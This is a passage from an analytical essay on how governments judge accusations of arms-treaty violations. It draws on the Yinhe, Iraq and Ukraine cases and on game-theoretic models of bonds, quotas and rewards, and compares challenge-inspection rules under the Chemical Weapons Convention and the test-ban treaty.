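Tkacik raised a third possibility, that China had fed American intelligence agencies false hints to embarrass them. He could never tell whether this had happened or whether the container had missed the ship. The running example treats false alarms as accidents. If the accused can plant them, a false alarm is weaker evidence of the accuser's bad faith, and the accuser has to ask who might have wanted it to see the evidence.

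The State Department did not apologise. According to Tkacik, the Chinese brought up the *Yinhe* from then on when they dismissed American intelligence. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried that the episode would make American officials too cautious, which is the danger Morris describes for a sincere adviser. One senior official told the newspaper that he didn't "give a good goddamn" whether the chemicals had been aboard. What mattered to him was that people noticed Washington was going to act. Other governments could reasonably take this as a sign of a motivated accuser, because the gain he described did not depend on China's guilt.

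### Iraq, 2002–03

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, nuclear programme and longer-range missiles. In 2002 the United States and Britain alleged that Iraq had kept or rebuilt some of them. UN inspectors returned that November after almost four years away. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the case to the Council with satellite photographs, intercepted conversations and drawings of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

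Powell said that one pair of photographs showed Iraq clearing a munitions depot before inspectors arrived, with trucks that analysts had identified as decontamination vehicles. Hans Blix, who then led the UN inspectors, disagreed nine days later in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003). He said that the depot was a declared site where Iraq would have expected a visit, and that the two images were taken weeks apart, so the movement could just as easily have been routine. If the movement was equally likely whether or not Iraq was hiding banned weapons, the likelihood ratio was 1 and the photographs should not have changed anyone's estimate.

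Nobody on the Council could check Powell's claim about the mobile laboratories. Much of the detail came from an Iraqi defector in Germany code-named Curveball, and German intelligence largely kept American officers from questioning him. Powell said four sources had described the laboratories. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled another of the four a fabricator when Powell spoke. In 2011 Curveball told *The Guardian* that he had invented his story because he wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown.

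A sincere accuser can therefore pass on cheap talk from an informant with his own motive. According to RFE/RL (2003), Blix suggested in June 2003 that some of the American evidence might have come from self-serving defectors. Most writers blame the agencies or the politicians who used their work, but Ferguson (2023) studies the period as a successful foreign disinformation campaign. The number of sources can also mislead. Four independent sources that each triple the odds of a violation together multiply those odds by 81, but four sources only triple the odds if three are repeating the first. An audience told only that there are four sources can't tell whether they are independent.

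Documents were easier to test once an outsider had them. One set purported to record an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The United States gave copies to the IAEA in February 2003, and in March, two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the agency told the Security Council that they were not authentic.

Powell's presentation didn't persuade the main doubters. According to the United Nations, France, China, Russia and Germany still supported continued inspections when the inspectors next reported.

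### What inspectors in Iraq got from tips

Blix had good reason to welcome tips in 2002, because information from a government had helped inspectors uncover important parts of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991. His teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Tips accounted for a small share of these inspections. The Iraq Inquiry, which examined Britain's role in the war, reports that Britain supplied about 30 pieces of intelligence covering 19 sites. Inspectors visited seven of the 19 and partly examined two more.

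Blix told the same inquiry that his inspectors had checked around three dozen sites named by British and American intelligence, according to Arab News. They found something in only three cases, none related to weapons of mass destruction, as he had told reporters in June 2003 (Los Angeles Times, 2003). His descriptions of the three finds vary. In a PBS interview he listed a dump of conventional ammunition, illegally imported rocket material and a stash of nuclear documents. In an article published by the IAEA he listed nuclear documents, rocket boosters and several empty chemical warheads. Iraq should have declared and destroyed such warheads, so if the second list is right, at least one tip exposed a breach, though a minor one.

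In January 2003 Blix and his colleagues began asking themselves, "If these tips are the best -- what is the rest?" Suppose a government was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons, and inspectors then followed 36 tips without finding any. The more often such tips would have succeeded if Iraq had been hiding weapons, the more the government's confidence should fall.

| Chance that each tip would find weapons if Iraq had them | Chance that all 36 would fail anyway | Probability that Iraq had weapons after 36 failures |
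|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

A government could stay confident only if it expected its tips to be nearly useless, which is hard to reconcile with trusting the agencies that supplied them. Blix said he was puzzled that anyone could be completely certain the weapons existed but have no certainty about where they were.

The table treats the tips' failures as independent. If Iraq had known the inspectors' plans and emptied every site in time, one cause would explain all 36 failures, and together they would count as little more than one failure. Powell made a similar argument when he claimed that sites had been cleaned up. Blix reported that all inspections took place without notice and that he had seen no convincing evidence of advance warning. His report made this explanation less likely but did not rule it out.

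Confidence could also rest on evidence unrelated to locations. Iraq had once run large weapons programmes, and one of its own documents suggested that 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix warned the Council not to conclude that the agent existed, but he wouldn't rule it out. Iraq said that it had destroyed its stocks in 1991, and in February 2003 it offered the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons. It had poured some of the other material into the ground, and Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure how much. The American-led search after the invasion concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, but Iraq had too few records to prove it.

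### The warnings about Ukraine, 2021–22

The United States showed far more of its evidence in the winter of 2021–22. *Operation Overshare* (*Harper's*, 2022) recounts that in early December officials began a series of authorised leaks and briefings to the *Washington Post*, which published satellite photographs of Russian forces moving towards Ukraine. By then outsiders could check such pictures. Media and non-governmental organisations now have access to satellite data and can verify government claims themselves, according to Chatham House's *The interconnected impacts of the Iraq war* (2023).

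Satellites could show that the troops were there but not whether Vladimir Putin meant to use them. To judge his intentions, other governments had to trust what Washington told them about its secret sources. LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022), which summarises a *Post* investigation, reports that only Britain and the Baltic states heeded the warnings of a full-scale war. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022) quotes a passage saying that officials in Paris and Berlin remembered how emphatic Washington had been about Iraq. Some also recalled that the United States had just overestimated how long the Afghan government would survive.

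French officials gave a fuller account in anonymous interviews for *Diplomacy at All Costs* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025). The study concludes that the false claims about Iraq still damaged American credibility in 2021, and a senior French officer described colleagues who doubted Washington's motives. But the officials also had reasons unrelated to Iraq for doubting that Russia would invade. They thought that Russia could get much of what it wanted by destabilising Ukraine from within, and that it had massed troops to extract concessions. At war games held by the French defence ministry, all the civilian experts thought a large-scale invasion very unlikely. French officials had also noticed that their American counterparts seemed unconcerned in the summer of 2021 about an essay in which Putin set out his claims on Ukraine.

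A low prior could have led France to disbelieve the warnings even if it trusted Washington. With the running example's flag rates, a government that gave an invasion a probability of 0.05 before the warnings, and was certain that the United States was sincere, would have raised that probability only to 0.46 after a warning. A government that started at 0.30 would have reached 0.60, even though it thought there was a one-in-five chance that Washington would warn regardless of the evidence. Ukraine's leaders doubted the warnings too. Volodymyr Zelensky asked Joe Biden to calm the messaging, partly because he feared economic panic.

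Russia invaded on 24 February, while Germany's foreign intelligence chief was in Kyiv. Soon afterwards, the head of the French armed forces, General Thierry Burkhard, acknowledged that the Americans had been right and said his own services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to cost Russia too much, according to The Independent's *France’s military spy chief ‘forced out after failing to predict Ukraine war’*. The interviews that stress Iraq came later, from officials who had misjudged Russia, and citing Iraq put part of the blame on Washington. Iraq probably contributed to the doubts, but these accounts may overstate how much.

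The warnings also contained mistakes. American officials had suggested two earlier dates for the attack, 20 January and 16 February, and many expected Kyiv to fall within days. *Ukraine, Iraq, and the failure of intelligence failure*, the introduction to a book on how people judge intelligence work, criticises treating "failure" as an objective measure. On Ukraine, the same agencies were right about the decision to invade but wrong about how the war would go, so their score depends on which prediction is being judged.

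### Did the record change anyone's trust?

Polls offer some evidence, almost all of it about the American public. Two years after the invasion of Iraq, Gallup found that less than half of Americans had confidence in their intelligence agencies and that half believed the Bush administration had deliberately misled them about Iraq's weapons (Carroll, *Public Doubts "Smarts" of U.S. Intelligence Community*). The second result is about politicians, not intelligence agencies. Neither result shows how much the error about Iraq's weapons changed opinion, because that would require comparing answers to the same questions from before the war.

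The University of Texas has repeated its survey questions about the intelligence agencies since 2017. The first round surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov, according to Lawfare. *Who Trusts the Intelligence Community* (Verdict, 2024) reports that each year roughly six in ten agreed that the agencies play a vital role in warning against foreign threats. Agreement did not obviously jump after the Ukraine warnings. But with samples of 1,000, a difference of less than about four percentage points between two rounds could be due to chance, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

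Politics and age seem to affect Americans' views of their intelligence agencies more than the agencies' record does. Between 2020 and 2021, when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump, Democrats became more likely to call the agencies vital and Republicans much less likely, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Public Attitudes on US Intelligence*. In 2024, 70% of baby boomers and 52% of millennials called them vital, according to Lawfare's *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)*.

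These polls can't show whether an exposed error makes people disbelieve the next accusation. Respondents can call an agency vital without believing what it says, and the researchers did not randomly remind some respondents of Iraq and others of Ukraine. The audience for a treaty accusation is also mostly foreign governments, and the best evidence about them is still what officials remember.

### Whose credibility is it?

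The French doubts count against the idea that credibility belongs only to a leader, since George W. Bush and Powell had been out of office for over a decade. This evidence comes from one ally's reaction to one error, though the error was very public and led to a war.

The three cases make it hard to separate a state's credibility from that of its agencies, because the CIA took part in all of them. The State Department's intelligence bureau looks more careful than the others because it dissented in 2002 from the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. But Tkacik worked there when he and his colleagues thought the *Yinhe* information was highly reliable. A foreign government usually hears one American position anyway and can't see which agency stands behind it.

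Being proved right about Ukraine didn't make Washington credible to Moscow. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia about a terrorist attack. Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail, although helping a rival was arguably against the US interest. Three days later, gunmen from Islamic State killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. An accuser's record therefore seems to matter most to governments that are neither its allies nor its rivals, as the theory predicts.

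The type of claim explains more of the pattern in these cases. The *Yinhe* and Iraq accusations concerned allegedly hidden objects, while the Ukraine warnings concerned a visible army and a decision that would soon become clear. Washington also had better sources on Russia's plans than it had had on Iraq's weapons, so the type of claim can't fully explain the contrast. French officials extended their distrust of the first kind of claim to the second, which suggests that audiences give the difference too little weight.

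### Predictions and charges about hidden weapons

Events usually reveal a false prediction. If Washington had invented the threat to Ukraine, everyone would have known within months, without inspectors or Russian cooperation. A charge about hidden weapons may never be settled, and in Iraq settling it took an invasion. Blix told the Security Council in June 2003 that full access should now make it possible to establish the truth (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003).

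This changes what a liar risks. In the earlier reputation example, permanent credibility is worth 100 points from next year, or 90 points today. An accuser would lose all 90 by making a false prediction that is certain to fail. If governments eventually settle only one in three charges about hidden weapons, a false charge would lose it 30 points on average. An accuser that would gain 50 points from a lie would then make the false charge but not the false prediction. Other governments should therefore give a dated prediction more weight than an undated charge from the same accuser, other things being equal.

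Predictions about a rival's choices can be hard to check afterwards, because an accurate warning may stop the event. If Putin had called off the invasion because of the publicity, the record would have looked the same as if Washington had been bluffing, and the French would have seemed right. The United States also warned that Russia would stage a provocation as an excuse to attack. Some analysts think the warnings stopped it from doing so, but nobody outside the Kremlin can be sure. An accurate warning can also seem false if it gives a date that passes without an attack. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* describes critics who used the fear of a "boy who cried wolf" to scorn the American statements shortly before the invasion.

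These three cases don't give an accuracy rate for the United States. Even if they were a random sample, one correct accusation in three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. They are also famous cases, and writers tend to remember accusations that failed in public or came true dramatically, so the successful tips of 1991 are missing. It is also unclear how to count accusations, since Iraq could be one false accusation or three dozen failed tips. Some successes never become public. American officials first tried quietly to persuade China to turn the *Yinhe* around, and if China had agreed, few people would have heard of the ship.

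## Can bonds, quotas and penalties make accusations honest?

Reputation is a slow and uneven restraint on accusers. A treaty's rules can instead discourage false accusations by requiring a deposit, limiting how many inspections each state can request, or fining states whose accusations are not upheld.

### What the cost has to depend on

Suppose an accuser with real evidence gains 50 points from an inspection, averaged over what inspectors might find, and an accuser without grounds gains 40 points from harassing its rival. A fee of 45 points per accusation would deter only the harasser. But if harassment were worth 60 points, any fee high enough to stop the harasser would stop the honest accuser too. A fixed fee can therefore separate the two only if the honest accuser gains more from an inspection than the harasser does.

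A cost, like the risk of losing a valued treaty, separates well-founded accusations from baseless ones only if it is higher for the baseless ones. Kartik distinguishes "burned money", which costs a sender the same whatever it knows, from a cost of lying, which depends on the truth. He counts penalties that follow a check on the facts as lying costs. Under a treaty, what an accuser loses should therefore depend on what inspectors find.

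### Deriving a bond

A *bond* is a deposit that the accuser forfeits if the inspection finds nothing. In the running example, inspectors find a violation after 45% of honest tips, so an honest accuser forfeits the bond with probability 0.55. They find a violation at 7% of suspect sites chosen without a tip, so an accuser that knows nothing about the site forfeits the bond with probability 0.93.

Let $G_1$ be the honest accuser's gain from an inspection, $G_0$ the gain from harassment and $B$ the bond. The honest accuser speaks if $G_1$ is at least $0.55B$, and the harasser stays silent if $G_0$ is less than $0.93B$. Both hold when

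$$\frac{G_0}{0.93}<B\le\frac{G_1}{0.55}.$$

A bond can deter a harasser without deterring an honest accuser only if the harasser's gain, $G_0$, is below about 1.7 times the honest accuser's gain, $G_1$. If the honest accuser gains 50 points and the harasser gains 60, any bond between about 65 and 91 points works, although no fixed fee could deter only the harasser. If the harasser gains 100, the bond would have to exceed 108 points, which an honest accuser wouldn't risk.

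Better inspections widen the range of accusers that a bond can separate.

| Chance that inspectors find a real violation | Honest accuser forfeits | Accuser without grounds forfeits | Harassment must be worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.1 times the honest gain |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1.4 times |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.7 times |
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 2.3 times |
| 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 2.5 times |

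Even with perfect inspectors, the limit is 2.5, because the honest accuser's intelligence still flags innocent sites. If the accused has time to clean up, the bond mostly punishes accusers for being slow.

A bond also gives accusers a reason to investigate before accusing. *Modeling Frivolous Suits* notes that most work on bad lawsuits considers plaintiffs who know their case is weak, while many people sue without having investigated. Suppose an accuser gains 50 points from any visit. Without a bond, it has no need to check its satellite images first. With a bond of 60 points, it loses about 6 points on average if it accuses without checking, but gains about 17 if it accuses only when the images raise a flag.

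### Wealth, small violations and missed ones

Losing the same sum hurts a poor state more than a rich one. Suppose a bond is worth three times as many points to a small accuser as to a great power. To deter a great power that gains 40 points from harassment, the bond must be worth more than 43 points to it, and therefore more than 129 to the small state. A small state with a real flag would then expect to lose 71 points to gain 50, so it would not make the accusation.

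Setting bonds in proportion to national income would remove this inequality, but what an accuser might see would still be hard to price. If a look inside a rival's most advanced facility were worth $10 billion to a government, the bond would have to exceed about $10.8 billion. Few honest accusers would deposit that much, and if a treaty required it, governments might never make accusations.

Even a well-chosen bond deters some true accusations. The 43-point bond that deters a harasser who would gain 40 points also deters any honest accuser who would gain less than about 24, so small violations are the first to go unreported. Weaker evidence raises this threshold. If the accuser's evidence made a violation only 30% likely, the inspection would find nothing 79% of the time, and the accuser would need to gain at least 34 points to risk the same bond.

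A treaty could encourage timid accusers by accepting confidential accusations. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) discusses schemes in which a third party holds reports until enough people have filed one. These schemes spare lone accusers from stigma, but the paper finds that they increase the risk of wrongful accusations. It also notes that even a small chance of a leak brings back the fear of retaliation.

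Who receives a forfeited bond matters too. If the accused receives it whenever an inspection finds nothing, a guilty state is paid for successfully hiding its violation. If the inspectorate keeps it, inspectors profit from finding nothing. Paying the bond into a fund that neither side controls avoids both problems.

### Paying accusers that prove right

Raising the penalty for failure discourages honest accusers unless the reward for success rises too. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1993) work this out for lawsuits in *Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs*. In their example, one plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning and another an 80% chance. A winner receives $100,000, a loser pays no penalty, and a trial costs each side $20,000, so both plaintiffs sue.

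If the award rises to $174,000 and losers pay $46,000, the weak plaintiff's expected gain just covers its trial costs, so a penalty one dollar higher would deter it from suing. The strong plaintiff still sues. A potential wrongdoer expects to pay $75,000 under either rule, so it has the same incentive to be careful, but total trial costs fall by half.

Adding a reward to the bond removes the limit of 1.7. Suppose again that harassment is worth 100 points and an honest accuser gains 50. If a find also earns the accuser 50 points, the harasser expects only 3.5 points from the reward, because it is right so rarely, while the honest accuser expects about 22. Any bond between about 111 and 131 points now deters the harasser but not the honest accuser.

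Under the US False Claims Act of 1863, private citizens can sue contractors that defraud the government and keep a share of the money recovered. The violator could pay a similar reward under a treaty, but only if it obeyed the ruling against it. Otherwise the other members would have to pay. Rewards also give accusers another reason to plant evidence, and they make bonds larger, which is hard on poor states. Polinsky and Rubinfeld ignore limits on wealth, and acknowledge that their reasoning, taken literally, calls for the highest possible awards and penalties.

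### When the accuser may have cheated too

A rival's own cheating can be another source of knowledge. Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher (2003), in *On Cheating and Whistle-Blowing*, model two players who compete for a prize worth 1, with doping in sport as their main example. Each secretly plays fair or cheats. If both make the same choice, the better player wins with probability $\sigma$. If only one cheats, the cheat always wins. Inspectors see who won and can test the winner at a cost of $k$. Catching a cheat is worth 1 to them. A winner caught cheating loses the prize and suffers a further penalty $P$.

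Without accusations, the players and the inspectors all have to be unpredictable. If nobody cheated, testing would be a waste, and if nobody tested, everyone would cheat. The better player cheats with probability $\alpha$ and the weaker one with probability $\beta$:

$$\alpha=\frac{1-\Psi+k(2\sigma-1)}{2\sigma},\qquad \beta=\frac{1-\Psi-k(2\sigma-1)}{2(1-\sigma)},$$

where $\Psi=\sqrt{(1-k)\,(1-k(2\sigma-1)^2)}$. Take $\sigma=0.6$, $k=0.5$ and $P=4$. Then $\Psi=0.7$, so the better player cheats with probability 0.33 and the weaker one with probability 0.25. The penalty doesn't appear in these formulas. If it rises, inspectors test less often, and the players cheat as much as before.

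Now let the loser accuse the winner. It receives a reward $r$ if a test confirms the accusation and pays a fine if the test clears the winner. A loser that cheated knows that the winner must have cheated as well, because a fair player could not have beaten it. It accuses and collects the reward. A loser that played fair can't tell whether it lost to a cheat or to a better or luckier opponent, so it says that it doesn't know. Inspectors test only after an accusation, and the chances of cheating become

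$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1-r+\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}P},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1-r+\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}P}.$$

The penalty now reduces cheating, because each player risks a test whenever its opponent has cheated too. The results below use a reward of 0.1 and a fine of 0.6.

| | Without accusations | With accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Better player cheats | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Weaker player cheats | 0.25 | 0.14 |
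| Winner has cheated | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Inspectors test the winner | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Inspectors catch a cheating winner | 0.06 | 0.04 |

These payments meet the model's conditions. The fine has to exceed the cost of a test, here 0.5, so that inspectors gain by following up any accusation. It must also exceed

$$\frac{r}{(1-\sigma)P-\sigma r},$$

or about 0.065, so that a fair loser doesn't gamble on an accusation. (The main text of the 2003 paper prints a plus sign in this denominator, but the derivation in its appendix gives the minus.) A fair loser here thinks the winner cheated with probability 0.39 at most, so accusing would lose it at least 0.32 on average. The penalty has to be above 2.65, or cheating would be so common that inspectors would want to test without an accusation. For the better player to cheat less than before, it has to be above 3.15.

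Both players expect to do better under this rule than without it, so two rivals could agree to it in advance. But it would work oddly in a treaty. A state that has complied never accuses anyone, and about nine in ten cheating winners are never tested because they cheated alone. The fear that the other side also cheated is what restrains them. An accusation is also a confession, since only a cheat would make one, and the model rewards it instead of punishing it. Few governments would welcome a treaty that rewarded one violator for exposing another.

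Berentsen and colleagues suggest that competition may matter less in arms inspection than in sport, but add that counter-examples are easy to think of. A race for a decisive technology would be a counter-example. Even in such a race, a state that cheated and still fell behind would seldom be certain that its rival had cheated, and a state that complied might have satellite evidence, which the model leaves out.

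*On Cheating and Whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, 2004) relaxes two of the assumptions. If tests catch a cheat only 70% of the time, a loser that makes a true accusation is fined 30% of the time. With the payments above, it expects to lose 0.11 by accusing, so it stays silent and the scheme fails. Raising the reward to 0.3 makes the scheme work again. With these tests, the players would cheat with probabilities 0.51 and 0.41 if nobody could accuse, and accusations reduce these to 0.38 and 0.21.

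The scheme is also fragile if cheating doesn't guarantee victory. If two equal players face the original payments and a cheater beats a fair opponent 90% of the time, a cheating loser would see only a 0.45 probability that the winner cheated, and the fine would deter it from accusing the winner. Cutting the fine to 0.1 and the penalty to 3 makes accusations worthwhile again. A harsher penalty can therefore backfire, because it makes cheating so rare that a cheating loser suspects it lost to a fair player.

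### Making the loser pay

Courts often deal with accusations that are cheap to make. Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, explain why filing a claim that is almost certain to lose can be profitable. A plaintiff with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 would never go to trial if the trial cost it $100, but it can file the claim for $25. The defendant loses the full $1,000 if it doesn't respond, and a defence costs $200, so it will pay up to $200 to settle, even though it knows that the plaintiff would drop the case if it fought back.

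An innocent state can face a similar choice if its only defence is to open a secret building. If opening it would do 20 points of harm and leaving the suspicion unanswered would do 100, the state would concede up to 20 points to have the accusation withdrawn. The comparison holds only if refusing to answer counts against the accused, so a nuisance accusation gains the accuser less when governments treat a refusal as weak evidence of guilt.

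Nuisance suits disappear from the model if the losing side pays both sides' costs, because an innocent defendant can then go to trial at no cost. The same rule makes plaintiffs more willing to go to trial when their chance of winning exceeds the defendant's share of total costs, and less willing when it is lower.

If an inspection costs the accused three times what it costs the accuser, making the loser pay both sides' costs helps only accusers with a better than 75% chance of a find. Honest accusers in a treaty are proved right only 45% of the time. For an accusation to be worthwhile, they would need a find to be worth about five times their own costs, compared with just over twice if each side paid its own. A losing accuser can also pay for lost working days at the inspected site, but it keeps what it learned about how the site works.

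The outcome of a case is a crude measure of whether the claim was reasonable. Bebchuk and Chang's *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory* (1996) shows that when plaintiffs can't predict the outcome, neither making the loser pay both sides' costs nor having each side pay its own leads them to sue in the right cases. The paper considers rules under which payment also depends on how decisively a side won.

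The same idea improves the bond. Suppose inspectors can prove an innocent site innocent 60% of the time and never clear a guilty one. If the accuser loses its bond only when they clear the site, an honest accuser loses it with probability 0.22 and one without grounds with probability 0.54. The bond can then deter groundless accusations without deterring honest ones as long as harassment is worth less than 2.5 times the honest gain, up from 1.7. The money can also safely go to the accused, because it has to prove its innocence to get it. This rewards an innocent state for letting inspectors in.

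Rasmusen notes that his definition of a nuisance suit depends on the rules of the court, so a hopeless case in one place might win in another. Treaty rules can vary in the same way. If a refusal to admit inspectors counts as a violation, an accusation with little evidence can succeed against a state that has something legal to hide.

Groundless claims may also have some benefit. Stone and Miceli (2013) ask in *The Impact of Frivolous Lawsuits on Deterrence* whether such lawsuits can make society better off by discouraging risky activities. A state that expects false accusations might avoid building ambiguous facilities, which would make real violations easier to spot. But it would also give up legal activities, and a rival could make accusations for that purpose.

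### Rationing challenges

A quota limits how many inspections a state can demand, so a state that uses one on an accusation gives up the best use it could have made of that inspection later.

In the earlier example of reciprocal inspections, a visit to a flagged site is worth about 55 points to the accuser, and one to an unflagged site about 12. With no limit or penalty, the accuser demands an inspection of every suspicious site, and 7% of the inspections find something.

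Now the accuser gets one challenge a year, and eight suspicious sites come up one after another. Saving the challenge for just one more site is worth 17 points on average, because that site has a one-in-eight chance of being flagged. Challenging an unflagged site is worth only 12, so the accuser lets unflagged sites pass. At the eighth site, if it still has the challenge, it uses it whether or not the site is flagged, because no sites remain. Over many years, 66% of its challenges rest on a real flag and 30% find a violation.

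The quota also blocks true claims. The accuser expects one flag a year on average, but some years bring two or more and it can act on only one, so 34% of flags are never reported. Returning the challenge when a violation is found, as professional tennis did when a player's challenge to a line call succeeded, reduces this to 21%. The quota then works like a bond, except that the accuser loses a challenge instead of money when no violation is found.

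A quota limits rich and poor states equally, but it creates other inequalities. If the rival had 80 suspicious sites a year, the accuser would expect ten flags but still have only one challenge. An alliance of five states has five challenges to use against a rival without allies. Tying the quota to the number of sites in the accused state helps with the first problem, and capping the inspections that any state must accept limits the second.

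Inspection errors do more harm under a quota than under a bond, because an accuser with no challenges left can't request a second visit if the first team misses a violation. A state that wants to cheat can also exploit the quota by waiting until its rival has used its challenge, or by making an innocent building look suspicious so that the rival wastes its challenge there.

A quota does least against an accuser that only wants access to its rival's buildings. It gains as much from a visit now as later, so it uses its challenge on whichever building holds the best secrets. The quota limits the harm to one inspection a year but doesn't make the accusation more believable. An accuser that plans to leave the treaty also has no reason to save challenges, so other governments should be wary of a state that uses all its remaining challenges at once.

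## How do existing treaties screen challenges, and are the rules used?

Two existing treaties let one member demand a short-notice inspection of another. Both screen these requests mainly by a vote of member governments and can penalize abuse, but the vote works in opposite ways in the two treaties.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, carries out its inspections. Under Article IX, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused must let the inspectors in. The director-general checks that the request is complete and helps the accuser correct it if necessary, but doesn't judge whether the allegation is likely to be true.

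The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because all 44 states it names must ratify it first and several haven't. The table uses the treaty text from the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019). Each treaty has an Executive Council, a smaller body of member governments that handles disputes.

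| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request an inspection | Any member | Any member |
| What the request must contain | All appropriate information behind the concern | Data from the treaty's monitoring stations, from a state's own technical means, or both |
| Council vote | Three quarters of all members (31 of 41) can stop the inspection | At least 30 of 51 members must approve it |
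| Time limit for the vote | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If the request is frivolous or abusive | The Council can stop the inspection, and after an abusive one it considers whether the accuser should bear some of the cost | The Council can make the accuser pay for preparations, and suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council |

### Votes that stop and votes that start

Negotiators of the test-ban treaty argued for a long time over what they called "red-light" and "green-light" approval, according to FAS's *Article IV*, a commentary giving the American reading of the text. Under a red-light rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under a green-light rule, it needs the Council's approval. Some states wanted to require a two-thirds majority, and negotiators compromised on 30 votes, which allowed them to finish the treaty.

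Suppose a quarter of each Council always sides with the accuser, a quarter always sides with the accused, and the rest are undecided. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused has 10 supporters and must win over all 21 undecided governments to stop an inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, the accuser has 13 supporters and must win over 17 of the 25 undecided governments to start one.

The grounds for a vote differ too. The chemical weapons Council can stop a request only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. It can't stop one just because it thinks the allegation is probably false. Members of the test-ban Council can vote against an inspection because they don't believe the accuser. In the running example, governments that see a one-in-five chance of bad faith would vote for an inspection. Those that see an even chance would vote against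 it, because an accusation raises their estimate of the probability of a violation only to 0.16. Under a green-light rule, an accuser's reputation therefore matters before inspectors can collect their own evidence.

The test-ban treaty partly makes up for this with a worldwide network of stations that listen for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. If the network's data independently tripled the odds of a violation, the sceptical governments' probability estimate would rise from 0.16 to 0.36, and they would vote for the inspection without trusting the accuser any more. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no comparable network, so a green-light rule would have made its inspections depend much more on the accuser's word.

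Some negotiators also objected to letting states base a request on data from their own satellites and sensors. According to FAS, they feared that the states with the most equipment would use it selectively. The United States insisted on allowing such data, and the final text does so if the state collected it in line with international law. But the text mentions only technical information, so an informant's story like Curveball's could not by itself support a request under the test-ban treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, doesn't restrict the kind of information an accuser can submit.

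Once a test-ban inspection has begun, it continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. Inspectors report within 25 days and can stay for 60, or for up to 70 more if the Council agrees. No state has to accept two inspections at once, so a state that had cheated could gain by having a friendly government request an inspection of an innocent site. That would be hard to arrange, because the request would still need 30 votes.

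### What an abusive request costs

Neither treaty punishes an accuser just because inspectors find nothing. This protects honest accusers, since even honest tips often lead to inspections that turn up no evidence. But the Council, whose members will include allies of both sides, then has to decide whether the accuser acted in good faith. Sending inspectors was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

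The financial penalties are also small compared with what a motivated accuser might gain from an inspection. Losing the right to request inspections is a more serious penalty for a state that expects to need them later. A quota makes an accuser choose its cases carefully for the same reason.

The rules on access limit what an accuser can gain from an inspection. Under both treaties, the accused can protect secrets unrelated to the alleged violation, as long as it tries to show its compliance in some other way. The accuser can propose an observer to accompany the inspectors, but the accused can refuse, in which case the inspectors record the refusal in their report.

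### Quotas without accusations, and complaints without inspectors

The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia instead let each side inspect the other without alleging anything. New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at places that held only undeployed ones. Inspectors chose the site at short notice.

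The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic halted them in 2020, close to the maximum the treaty allowed. A visit implied no accusation, so finding nothing wrong embarrassed nobody, and the quota didn't need to discourage false charges. It limited how much each side could learn about the other's forces. But inspectors could visit only declared sites. A tip about a secret missile store would have gone to a joint commission of the two governments, where the accused government could block any further step.

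The Biological Weapons Convention has no quotas or standing inspectorate. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations, or complain to the UN Security Council and submit all possible evidence. Members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Security Council starts, but each of the five permanent members can veto one. Under this green-light rule, the United States, Russia and China can each block investigations of themselves.

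In 1997, Cuba asked for consultations under the Biological Weapons Convention, alleging that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest over the island. The members that examined the charge could not reach a definite conclusion, and they had no inspectors to send. In 2022, Russia made the first complaint to the Security Council under the convention, about laboratories in Ukraine, but it did not win enough votes for an investigation.

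### Twenty-nine years without a challenge

By July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No state had requested the related procedure for investigating the alleged use of chemical weapons either. No later request had become public by late November 2026.

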